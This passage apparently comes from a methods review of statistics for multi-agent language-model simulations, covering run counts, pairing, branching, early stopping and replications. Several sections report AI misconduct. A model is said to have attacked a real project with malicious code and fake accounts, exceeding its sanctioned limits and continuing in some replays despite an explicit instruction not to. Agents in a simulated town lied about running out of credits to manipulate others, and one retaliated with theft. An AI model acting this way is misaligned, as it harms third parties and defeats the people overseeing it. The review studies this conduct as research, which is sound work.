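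In the card-dealing test, nine of the twenty cards are marked "collapse", and there are 167,960 ways to distribute them over the twenty runs. In 31,060 of these, the old version gets six or more collapse cards, and in another 31,060 it gets three or fewer. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,120/167,960, or 0.37.

The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 60 percentage points to a rise of about 12, so the result does not establish that the new version is safer or that the two versions are alike. With 6 collapses in 10 runs on the old version, even 1 in 10 on the new one would give p = 0.057, and only 0 in 10 would be significant.

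To detect a true fall from 60% to 30% with 80% power, the team needs about 42 runs per version, or 84 in total, which would cost about $590 with E2Sim or $8,650 with Concordia. The team has to run the old version before its retirement date. If it compares new runs with saved results from the old version instead, any change in the harness, the serving software or live data will look like an effect of the new version.

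### When a safety conclusion expires

A claim about one snapshot, such as "Claude Sonnet 4.6 towns collapse in fewer than 1% of runs", requires runs on only that snapshot. "Claude towns rarely collapse" is a broader claim about a family of models, including versions that do not yet exist. A study can support a claim about the family's past versions by testing several of them and reporting each one separately. Extending the pattern to the next version is a forecast, and the swings in cooperation that Affonso measured make it risky.

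For many scientific questions, a result about a retired snapshot remains useful. If model A's town collapsed once, that still shows that a society of language-model agents can collapse in that way. But a claim that a deployed system is safe is about the model running now. If 299 runs without a collapse supported a 1% upper limit on the old version's collapse rate, those runs don't count toward a limit for its successor.

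A team might need fewer new runs if it had good evidence that the two versions behave alike in the town. Similar answers to test prompts are weak evidence, because the prompts leave out most of the interaction.

When a provider updates a model without announcing it, researchers don't know when their conclusion stops applying. If a check shows a change, every run since the last clean check is in doubt, so checking daily instead of monthly puts at most a day of runs at risk rather than a month. A deployed system needs the same checks for as long as anyone relies on the conclusion.

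Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints and found no suspected change in 160 of them, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they argue that unannounced changes make safety testing practically useless. But the system in use tomorrow may still differ from the one tested today, which is a good reason to state the snapshot, the provider and the test dates in the conclusion itself, and to decide in advance which changes will require new runs. Protections written in ordinary code, such as a minimum daily food ration for every agent, still apply when the model changes.

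## Getting more from a few expensive runs

A team that must finish before its model snapshot is retired may have time or money for only 40 runs, but distinguishing a 20% collapse rate from a 50% one takes about 39 runs per model. The team can learn more from its 40 runs by choosing the size of each run carefully, matching the two conditions, restarting runs from saved states and planning when to stop.

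### More agents, longer runs or more runs

Suppose each run has a fixed cost F, mainly for setting it up and checking its log, plus a cost c for each agent on each simulated day. A run with m agents and T days then costs F + cmT, and a budget B for one condition pays for this many runs:

k = B / (F + cmT)

If the outcome is an average over agents, its variance is again τ²/k + s²/(km), with τ² for luck shared within a run and s² for differences between agents. If F is zero, halving the population doubles the number of runs, and the variance becomes

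τ²/(2k) + s²/(km)

Splitting the same total number of agents across twice as many runs halves the shared part of the mean's variance and leaves the individual part unchanged. With model A's intraclass correlation of 0.42, twenty runs of five agents would give a standard error about 25% smaller than ten runs of ten.

A fixed cost makes small runs less attractive. Comparing the variance before and after halving shows that a smaller population helps only if

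m² > 2Fs²/(cTτ²)

If F equals the cost of 20 agents for a whole run, the right-hand side is about 55 for model A. Halving then helps only if the town has at least eight agents.

These calculations assume that small towns behave like large ones, which is often untrue for collapse. Suppose each agent independently has an 85% chance of becoming inactive. All the agents become inactive in 20% of runs with ten agents and 44% of runs with five. The gap between two models could also change with town size. A team making a claim about ten-agent towns therefore has to run towns of that size or show that the gap is similar at both sizes. Showing that with the same precision takes about four times as many runs as comparing the two models at one size.

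Shorter runs also save money, especially if prompts grow as memories accumulate, but they can end before the outcome appears. In the naming games in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the median run had three or fewer names left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had reached a single name. A study that stopped there could measure how fast names disappear but not how often a population settles on one name.

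The number of runs can matter more than their length. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with no set goals write to one another on three simulated platforms. They ran the simulation ten times from the same start, for about 700 hours in total, on 32 high-end GPUs. Most pairs of agents soon stopped talking, but a few stayed in contact for at least seven consecutive hours.

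Some pairs of agents formed in several worlds, and pairs that did so in five or more were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. The researchers could not detect this pattern with only five worlds, so they would probably have missed it if they had spent the same 700 hours on five runs of double length.

### Pairing the conditions

Pairing runs cancels some of the random variation that affects both conditions. The team draws a set of personas, a town layout and a schedule of external events, such as storms and failed harvests, and runs both models on that draw. It makes a new draw for the next pair.

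Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the outcomes of the two runs in pair i, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. (This ρ links the two runs of a pair, not the agents within a run.) The difference has variance

Var(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Averaging over n independent pairs divides this by n, so the variance of the mean difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The variance of the mean difference between paired runs is 2σ²/n when ρ = 0, the same as for unpaired runs, and half that when ρ = 0.5. If the standard deviation is 3.5 agents, detecting a difference of three agents takes about 22 runs per model at ρ = 0 and about 13 at ρ = 0.5. Pairing loses little precision if the correlation turns out to be zero. With ten pairs, the paired analysis gives a confidence interval about 8% wider than the unpaired one.

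Pairing can cancel only the variance that comes from the shared inputs. All ten of model A's runs had the same starting state, so giving model B that state would not reduce the variance further. If the team draws a new town for each pair, σ will probably grow, but pairing cancels much of the increase, and the result covers many towns instead of one.

### Why shared seeds may achieve little

A team can also try to match the random numbers the language models use. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on single answers. Its sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If two models receive the same random numbers and have similar probabilities, they usually pick the same token.

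On multiple-choice questions about computer science, the method needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy when comparing two small Llama models. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was almost zero for very different ones. The method also requires control of the sampler, and its basic form requires models with the same token vocabulary.

In a town, any benefit from shared model seeds is likely to fade quickly. Once one agent says something different, the other agents' prompts change, and the same random number then selects from different candidate words. Even single-agent runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, and a run of a town can contain thousands of model calls. A team should therefore plan for shared model seeds to produce a correlation near zero between runs.

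External events are easier to match. If the program fixes the schedule before the run, both towns get a storm on day 6 regardless of what the agents have said to each other.

Matching luck does not change the average difference between models, but it can change how often one model beats the other. Suppose towns collapse in 20% of runs with model A and 50% with model B. If the runs in a pair are independent, model B's town is the only one to collapse in 40% of pairs, and model A's is the only one in 10%. If their luck matches perfectly, the figures are 30% and 0%. The difference in collapse rates is 30 percentage points in both cases, so it is safer to report than a count of wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that win rates can rank three models differently depending on whether the models share random numbers.

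### Branching from saved states

Branching restarts a run partway through to find out what else could have happened. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use the same idea to study a single model's reasoning, by keeping the first part of a text and generating the rest many times. For a town, the procedure has four steps:

1. Save the town's complete state at regular times, as in multilevel splitting.
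2. Restart from a checkpoint with the recorded model replies and confirm that the program reproduces the original log.
3. Start several continuations from each checkpoint with new random numbers.
4. Compare how much outcomes vary among continuations of the same checkpoint and between different checkpoints.

Suppose a run with model A ended in collapse, and the team makes ten continuations from each of five checkpoints:

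| Restart at the end of day | Collapses in ten continuations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 |

Collapse probably became very likely between days 6 and 9. The team can read the log for those days and add branches from days 7 and 8. Ten continuations from each day give only a rough estimate of the collapse rate, with 95% intervals of 7% to 65% for day 6 and 55% to almost 100% for day 9.

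To learn when towns in general become committed to an outcome, the team has to branch from several original runs. Suppose the continuations of four runs have true collapse rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% when they branch from day 3, and 0%, 0%, 0% and 80% when they branch from day 9. The average is 20% both times, so the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance between the four runs is 0.005 on day 3, or 3% of the total, and 0.12 on day 9, or 75%. Most of what decides the outcome therefore happens between those days. If the rates are estimates, the team first has to subtract from the between-run variance the part that comes from having few continuations.

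*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows this pattern in one model's long solution to a mathematics problem. With 16 continuations from each point, the estimated chance of a correct answer moved between 62% and 100% in the first quarter of the text and later stayed at 100%. The choice of individual words was still uncertain in the later part, but it no longer affected the answer.

The team can also group continuations by what happens first. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) tested game-playing programs and found that differences between first actions accounted for 3.1% of the variance in results for a strong program and 40.5% for a weak one. The strong program usually chose the same first action in every continuation, so nearly all the variation came from later events.

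Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, branched a five-agent committee's 20-round discussion of health financing. Sixteen restarts without any change reproduced the original exactly. The researchers then made small changes inside the model at points where two words were almost tied to come next. They selected 15 branches in which the text differed from then on, and only three of these ended with a different decision. Because of this selection, three in 15 does not estimate how often small disturbances change decisions.

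### Testing a change on a branch

A checkpoint also lets researchers experiment in the middle of a run. Alisch and colleagues restarted a world after two agents had exchanged memories and conversation histories, and each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, build such experiments into a simulation framework. The program replays the recorded actions up to the chosen step, which takes no model calls, and then continues with and without an intervention such as a media campaign. They attribute any later difference to the intervention alone, but one branch of each kind can't establish this, because chance also affects the agents' later decisions. Separating the effect of the intervention from chance requires several branches with it and several without it.

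Starting both groups from the same history makes the comparison more precise, because differences between histories cancel, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) derives for teams of language-model agents. But the effect may depend on the history. If it varies between histories with variance ω², and outcomes vary by v among branches of the same kind, then J histories with b branches of each kind give a mean effect with variance

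ω²/J + 2v/(Jb)

Adding more branches reduces only the second term. A food ration might save a town whose agents still have some trust in each other but fail in one where they are already fighting, and a hundred branches from one town would not show the result in the other.

Branches of one run are therefore not independent runs. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that averaging fresh continuations gives an unbiased estimate for the history they share, which is narrower than an estimate for all histories. In the example above, 75% of the variance on day 9 lies between runs. Twenty branches from one day-9 checkpoint have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.75, or about 15, so they give only as much information about the overall collapse rate as about 1.3 independent runs. Multilevel splitting can estimate that rate from continuations because it also records how often new runs reach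 each stage.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing it on a hacking exercise. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the event many times to study how readily the model would do it again.

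During long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed words that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake tool responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

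Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications (95% interval: about 86% to 100%). When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 replays, or 12% (95% interval: about 3% to 31%).

These rates apply to a model that is already about to carry out this attack. They do not estimate how often a new run reaches that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 original runs (21%), including actions less severe than the attack on the maintainer.

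To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran Mythos 5 five times on each. The model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of the 500 runs. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points if the five runs of a scenario are independent and 4.9 if they always have the same outcome, so the estimate is fairly precise for scenarios of this kind even in the worst case.

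A replay is also informative only if the model treats it like the original event. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated. Each of these experiments involved only one agent. In a town, the other agents would react to the attack, and a replay would have to restore their memories too.

### Looking at the results early

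Large effects can be detected with few runs. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for high payoffs. By default, nearly all agents began at the centre. A rule that randomised their first choices raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, with a Cohen's d of 0.72. Detecting an effect this large with 80% power takes about 18 pairs of games. The study had 480 games per condition, although it also used them for other questions.

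A team could save runs by checking its results partway through, but using the usual significance threshold at each check raises the false positive rate. Suppose the team tests after ten runs per model and, if p is above 0.05, adds ten more runs per model and tests again. If the models do not differ and the outcome follows a bell curve, the chance of a false positive is about 8%, not 5%. It rises to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the team keeps adding runs and testing without limit.

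A sequential design fixes the number of looks in advance and uses stricter thresholds. Let Z₁ be the difference after half the runs, in standard errors, and let Z′ be the same quantity for the second half alone. The result for all the runs is

Z₂ = (Z₁ + Z′)/√2

The test statistics at the two looks, Z₁ and Z₂, have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, because the first look uses half of the data and the second uses all of it. A threshold of 2.18 (p below 0.029) at both looks, instead of 1.96, keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%.

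For the town, the team could look at the results after ten runs per model and again after 20. With ten runs each, the exact test gives p below 0.029 only if the two models differ by at least six collapses. If the counts are two and six at the first look, p is 0.17 and the team continues. If the final counts are 4 of 20 and 12 of 20, p is 0.022 and the difference is significant. Final counts of 4 and 11 give p = 0.048, which would have been significant without the early look but isn't with it.

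If the true collapse rates are 20% and 70%, this design has about a 41% chance of stopping halfway, and it needs about 32 runs on average instead of 40. A study that stops early will overestimate the gap, because the true gap is 50 points and the study can stop only if the observed gap is at least 60. Researchers should therefore report that the study stopped early and not treat the observed gap as a typical estimate.

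### Cheaper models and early indicators

A team can use a cheaper model to find bugs in the program and to choose which rules to test with the expensive model. This screening can discard a rule that matters only for the expensive model, so the team should also test a few randomly chosen discarded rules with that model. It should make new runs for the rules it keeps, since some of them passed the screening by luck.

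An early indicator, such as the amount of food on day 3, can save money in a different way. Suppose the team makes n full runs and enough short ones to have N early measurements in total. The early measurement predicts a share r² of the variance in the final outcome, where r is their correlation. The team can average this part over all N runs but the remainder only over the n full runs, so the estimated mean has a variance of about

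σ²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

If a short run costs a fifth as much as a full one, the budget for 40 full runs could instead pay for 30 full runs and 50 short ones. This mix gives a more precise estimate than 40 full runs only if r, the correlation between short-run and full-run results, is above about 0.63. With r = 0.5, it is less precise.

Alisch and colleagues found a real but weak early indicator of whether two agents would form a lasting connection. They measured the emotions and traits that the agents expressed during their first two hours of contact. Pairs whose expression of traits was similar and unusually strong formed a lasting connection 1.3 times as often as average, but the average was only 4.2%, so most of these pairs did not form one. The indicator worked with two other collections of personas and in one world with another model, but it failed in ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout. The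 early choices in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment were much better predictors, though how well they predicted also depended on the model.

An indicator can predict outcomes well within each condition and still miss the difference between conditions. If model B's agents start stealing only on day 8, they could have the same amount of food on day 3 as model A's agents. Before replacing full runs with an indicator, a team should check that it reproduces known differences between conditions with the same model, population size and kind of intervention.

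### Borrowing from related studies

A hierarchical Bayesian model combines several small studies without assuming that they all measure exactly the same effect. It treats each study's true effect as a draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation T, and it estimates both from all the studies. If one study's own estimate has standard error s, the model's estimate for that study is

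μ + [T²/(T² + s²)] × (study's own estimate − μ)

The model pulls a study's estimate toward the average more strongly when the study is noisier. It also needs a prior for T, set before looking at the data, that represents how much the studies are likely to differ.

Suppose three studies of similar towns each have four runs per model and find that model A ends with 1, 4 and 7 more active agents than model B. With a standard deviation of 3.5 between runs, each estimated difference has a standard error of about 2.5 agents. The table shows the results for two possible values of T.

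| Assumed T | Estimate for the third study | Average effect, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| 5 agents | 6.4 | −2.3 to 10.3 |

The average effect is clearly positive with the smaller value and uncertain with the larger one. The data favour the smaller value by only about 1.6 to 1, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. A team with so few runs should show its result under several priors. It should also pool only studies with closely related models and rules, since a pattern can be specific to one setup. For example, the recurring pairs that Alisch and colleagues found appeared only in their main configuration.

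### A plan for forty runs

For the ten-agent town, a team with 40 runs could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim that model B's town collapses in a larger share of runs than model A's, and fix the definition of collapse, the model snapshots and the analysis.
2. Prepare 20 draws of personas, layout and external events, and spread them over ten versions of the prompts. Keep the ten agents and fifteen days, because the claim is about towns of that size and length.
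3. Run both models on each draw, in random order, and save a checkpoint every day.
4. After ten pairs, with each prompt version used once, compare the collapse rates with the exact test. Stop if p is below 0.029. Otherwise, run the other ten pairs and apply the same threshold to all 40 runs.
5. Publish the result of every run and the difference in collapse rates with its confidence interval. If money remains, branch from the checkpoints of towns that collapsed.

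The exact test does not account for the pairing, so it is conservative if the two runs in a pair tend to have similar outcomes. The design has a little over 80% power if the true rates are 20% and 70%, but only about 60% if they are 20% and 60%.

If model A's town collapses in 4 of 20 runs and model B's in 12 of 20, the team can claim that model B's town collapses more often across the sampled towns and prompts. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 62. The team cannot claim from these runs that model A's town rarely collapses. Even with no collapses in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

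## What published studies report and how they hold up

To judge a simulation study, readers need to know how many runs it used and what stayed fixed between them. Many papers leave out one or both. Downes and colleagues, who rebuilt the two-name game, also reviewed 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026. They scored each detail 2 if someone rebuilding the simulation could work it out fully from the paper and its linked files, 1 if only partly, and 0 if not at all.

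| Detail | Share of papers scoring 0 |
|---|---|
| Number of repetitions | 37% |
| Exact build of the model | 100% |
| How the program finds the action in a model's answer | 39% |
| Whether it asks again after an unreadable answer | 85% |
| How often answers were unreadable | 93% |

In the 37% of papers with no usable number of repetitions, readers can't tell whether an average comes from one run or fifty, so they can't calculate its standard error. The researchers may have made many runs, but readers can't confirm it.

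A build identifier shows which version of the model and its serving software produced an answer. None of the 28 papers recorded one, though researchers often cannot get it. Amazon Bedrock, the service that Downes and colleagues used for their own experiment, does not provide one.

None of the papers fully specified its main model call, the request that produces an agent's behaviour. The average paper left about 25 choices open. If each choice had only two options, more than 33 million (2²⁵) versions of the simulation would fit the same published description. Most of these versions might behave alike. In the naming game, only one of the seven changes had a detectable effect, but that change decided the outcome.

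Papers that drew conclusions for policy described their main call less completely than papers that proposed a mechanism. The policy papers scored an average of 0.72 out of 2, and the mechanism papers averaged 1.00. There are only nine policy papers and eleven mechanism papers, and a t-test on their scores gives p of about 0.07. Policy papers also tend to use more complicated agents, which need more description.

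One person did all the coding, and nobody checked how often a second coder would agree. This matters most for scores that depend on whether a description is complete or partial, and less for the number of repetitions, which a paper either reports or doesn't.

### Single runs, openly disclosed

A team with the resources for only one run can still report that it ran the simulation once. Zhang and colleagues list how many times they repeated each of the seven case studies in their report on SOCIOVERSE2, a framework for branching simulated societies.

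| Case study | Repetition |
|---|---|
| Ten classic social models with language-model agents | 3 runs per language model |
| Opinions on social media | 3 runs per scenario |
| Segregation in Chicago | 5 seeds |
| Drug procurement | 1 training run per task, then 1,000 test episodes |
| Consumer confidence | 1 run per region |
| Purchasing managers' index | 1 run |
| German car market | 1 run |

They explain that each run in the last three cases covers years of data, and that repeating runs of this size would exceed a typical research budget. For these cases they give estimates without confidence intervals and compare the estimates with those from other forecasting methods.

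Stating the number of runs is much better than leaving it out, because it tells readers what the error figures refer to. The consumer-confidence run covers 75 months, so it gives a fair picture of how well that run tracked the official index, but it does not show how much a second run would have differed. If that difference is larger than the simulation's lead over a rival method, the ranking could change with the next run. Running 15 of the 75 months five times would take about as much computation as one more full run and would give a first estimate of the variance.

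The 1,000 test episodes in the procurement study are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they all use agents from the same training run. They measure chance variation during testing, but not how differently the agents might have turned out if training had started from another seed.

### Three kinds of replication

When a second team repeats a study, what it learns depends on what it keeps from the first.

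| Kind of replication | What the second team keeps | Possible reasons for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Program, prompts and settings | Chance, a changed model or a faulty installation |
| Rebuilding from the description | Only what the paper and its files specify | A missing detail that matters, or a mistake in either program |
| Testing the idea in a new design | The hypothesis | A finding that holds only in the first design, or a new design that tests something else |

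Getting the same result from a rerun makes chance a less likely explanation, but a rerun repeats any mistake in the original program. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game and also used a different model. A study with a new design tests the broadest claim, and its failures are the hardest to interpret.

### Three teams and one fishing lake

GovSim, the fishing-lake simulation, has received a lot of attention from researchers doing replications. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely.

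The original study also had versions about grazing land and pollution. It found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best survival rate was below 54%. Weaker models did better when given a "universalization" prompt, which asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Curvo and colleagues reran the fishing version with three runs per setup, and all eight models tested in both studies passed or failed as they had in the original. In every run, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for twelve months, while the other six models emptied it within two.

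Three runs would normally be too few, but for each of these models, survival time was the same in all three. Chance could do little to change the outcome because the rules have agents make their first catch before they can talk, and most of the weaker models took far too much straight away.

The claim that only large models cooperate is about models, though, so the model is the unit of analysis. There are 28 ways to pick two survivors out of eight models, so if size made no difference, the chance that the two survivors would be the two strongest models is 1/28, or about 0.036. Even that overstates the evidence, because four of the eight are Llama models and are hardly independent. Curvo and colleagues' rerun also doesn't test the 54% figure, since it left out the other two versions of the game.

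van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results on model size. When they added newer models, those trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested newer small models and got a different result on model size. One of these models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sustained the resource. It is therefore no longer true that only the largest models cooperate, though this doesn't contradict the original result for 2024 models.

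Silverio et al. also found a simpler explanation for the universalization effect. The prompt told agents that the fish would decline if everyone took more than a certain number of tons, and most of the improvement came from giving them that number. Rerunning the original prompt more times would have confirmed that it works but wouldn't have shown why, because it always included both the moral principle and the number.

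Curvo and colleagues then changed the scenario without changing the underlying mathematics. In the new version, the agents share a house and have to clear rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. Llama-3-8B lasted two months at the lake but all twelve in the house, and GPT-4o mini went from one month to twelve. A small model's failure to cooperate at the lake is therefore a poor predictor of what it does in another setting, even one with the same mathematics.

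They also tested groups that mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent kept the lake from collapsing for twelve months in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o mini agents, one run survived and two collapsed. With two or fewer DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run collapsed. GPT-4o mini agents reduced their catches after talking to the stronger model, but when there were too many of them, they had already overfished the lake in the first month. Four GPT-4 Turbo agents, which never failed on their own, lost the lake after about four months when one GPT-4o mini agent joined them.

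Even in this careful study, the number of runs is unclear. The methods section gives five runs per model for new experiments, but the description of the three-and-two mix covers only three. A caption for the universalization results refers to a single run, although the table below it contains standard deviations, which require at least two runs.

Other replications cast doubt on whether interaction between agents matters. Garcia et al. (2025) reproduced a study of negotiating agents and found that in many scenarios a single agent could do about as well as several agents talking to one another.

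### Five findings with the prompts changed

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that no number of reruns would expose. They propose six requirements for simulations used to make claims about human societies. Agents should have distinct profiles, interact with each other and keep memories. Prompts should not steer them towards the expected result, and the agents should not be able to recognise the experiment. Researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people.

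Of the 34 studies that could be assessed, only three, including Smallville, met all six requirements. None of the requirements concerns the number of runs, so meeting them doesn't show how often Smallville's agents would manage to hold their Valentine's Day party in repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues reran neither Smallville nor Project Sid, and neither is among the 28 simulations in Downes and colleagues' review.

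Zhou and colleagues chose five studies, repeated each with its published prompts and data, and then changed the design.

| Original finding | What they changed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | "Multiple" | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Relationships among three agents become balanced | Added personalities and conversation, hid the others' relationships | 64 starting states, 10 runs each | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
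| Messages survive a chain of retellings | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | 20 texts, 5 chains each | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Agents follow the majority | Replaced a count of the others' answers with a discussion | 2,152 questions | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Agents with many friends attract more | Added personalities and conversation, hid the number of friends | 5 networks of 300 agents | The pattern came closer to real data |

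The results on relationships are precise enough that the drop of 26 percentage points would be about three standard errors even if the ten runs from each starting state always agreed and so counted as one. Zhou and colleagues traced most of the drop to the agents' awareness of the experiment. When the prompt made the purpose obvious, agents often cited the theory of social balance by name in their reasoning and then behaved as it predicts.

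The number of runs in the fake-news test is unclear. The two figures, 56.11% and 32.78%, equal 101/180 and 59/180 to two decimal places. The test used 30 agents and six news stories, and 30 × 6 = 180, so "multiple" runs may mean one for each story. In that case, the drop is based on six runs per version. About a third of the agents still accepted the fake news after the drop.

The fake-news and telephone tests are the easiest to interpret because each changed a single instruction. If agents retell a story accurately only when told to, the accuracy comes from the instruction, not the society. The test of majority influence is harder to interpret because a prompt stating that ten others chose answer B gives an agent firmer evidence than a conversation in which several others lean towards B. Agents might change their minds less often after the conversation because they learned less about the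 majority, and a person might do the same.

Zhou and colleagues write that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" when studies follow their principles. That is too strong for these five, since three effects became weaker, one became stronger, and the telephone messages still decayed, but faster. Their broader point holds, because the original teams could not have found these changes by repeating their simulations, even a thousand times.

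### Emergence World

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI presented Emergence World, a virtual town that Akkil and colleagues built with more than 40 locations, live news and New York weather. Its ten agents have over 120 tools, including ones for voting, stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings. They need credits to recharge their energy, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. A proposal becomes law with 70% approval.

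The researchers ran five worlds for fifteen days each. In four of them, one model drove all ten agents. The fifth mixed three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The company's announcement, also by Akkil and colleagues, gives these crime totals, which count successful punches, thefts and arsons:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
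| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but neglected to keep themselves alive. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and voted in favour 98% of the time, which the researchers describe as rubber-stamping.

Totals can be misleading when worlds last for different lengths of time. The Grok world had fewer than a third as many crimes as the Gemini world, but both had about 46 a day.

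The same problem affects a less flattering result for Claude. The paper reports that the crime-free Claude world had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent told others it had run out of credits and would soon shut down when records showed it still had some. The Grok world had four such cases, but the daily rates were close, at 1.2 in the Claude world and about 1 in the Grok world. The 18 cases were also not all separate events, because a lie sent to five agents counts as five, and all 29 suspicious messages in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The ranking is therefore weak. The finding that agents can obey every rule against violence and still deceive each other is solid, but the company's announcement omits it.

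### What "several times" could mean

Both accounts state that the team ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but each world's overall behaviour was consistent. Both show one representative run per world. The paper adds that the results are not a ranking of models.

The bound for runs without a collapse also applies here. If all n runs of a world end in its typical way, the true rate of that ending could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n).

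| Runs, all alike | Lowest rate left open (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

If "several" means three runs, the Grok world could die out in as few as 37% of runs, or 55% if it means five. A "consistent" result across so few runs therefore doesn't show that the world nearly always dies out.

Pooling the five worlds gives a little more information. If each world had three runs and all fifteen ended in the way typical of their world, the average rate of typical endings across the worlds would be at least 0.05^(1/15), or 82%, with 95% confidence. One world could still be much less predictable than the others.

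All of this depends on what Akkil and colleagues counted as the same behaviour. They labelled each world by judgement, and the labels don't quite match the team's definitions. "Collapse" means that fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the fifteen days are over. The GPT-5-mini, mixed and Grok worlds all meet that definition, but the GPT-5-mini world is labelled "dysfunction", which by definition requires an intact population. With labels this loose, two runs that ended quite differently could both be counted as typical.

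The worlds also share one set of prompts, which are inconsistent about violence. The prompts describe violence as criminal but list punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, which every agent needs. The conflict mediator's role description recommends physical confrontation. The crime totals reflect how each model responded to this contradiction, and different wording could change them a great deal. The Grok agents also used a version of the model that does not reason before answering.

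### Did Claude agents learn to steal?

According to the company's announcement, Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed populations. This suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which the paper calls normative drift. The paper concludes that safety is a property of the whole population of agents as well as of the model.

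The evidence is three acts by one agent in one run. A Gemini agent named Flora had been burning down buildings for days. Kade, one of the two Claude agents, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice on day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world and broke no other rules. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke none.

The paper's definition of crime excludes threats, so only two of Kade's three acts in the mixed world count as crimes. Kade had a clean record in the Claude world, but took only 1,826 actions there. If the three acts fell at random among all 5,948 of Kade's actions, the chance that all three would fall in the mixed world is (4,122/5,948)³, or 33%. The contrast between the worlds is stronger because the other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes. But Kade's three acts were part of a single quarrel, so they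 are closer to one event than to three independent ones.

Provocation may be a simpler explanation than learning for Kade's retaliation. Nobody in the Claude world burned down Kade's home, so that world doesn't show how a Claude agent responds to arson. Kade may have been as ready to retaliate on the first day as on the tenth. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers could run ten Claude agents and have the program burn the same buildings on the same days. If the agents retaliate just as often, provocation is enough to explain it. The platform can already stage attacks and disasters, so this would need only more runs.

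The better evidence that agents' companions affect their behavior comes from Grok. Its agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were only with each other, but in 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed world. At the higher rate, they would have committed about 105 violations there. Random variation between single actions cannot explain this gap.

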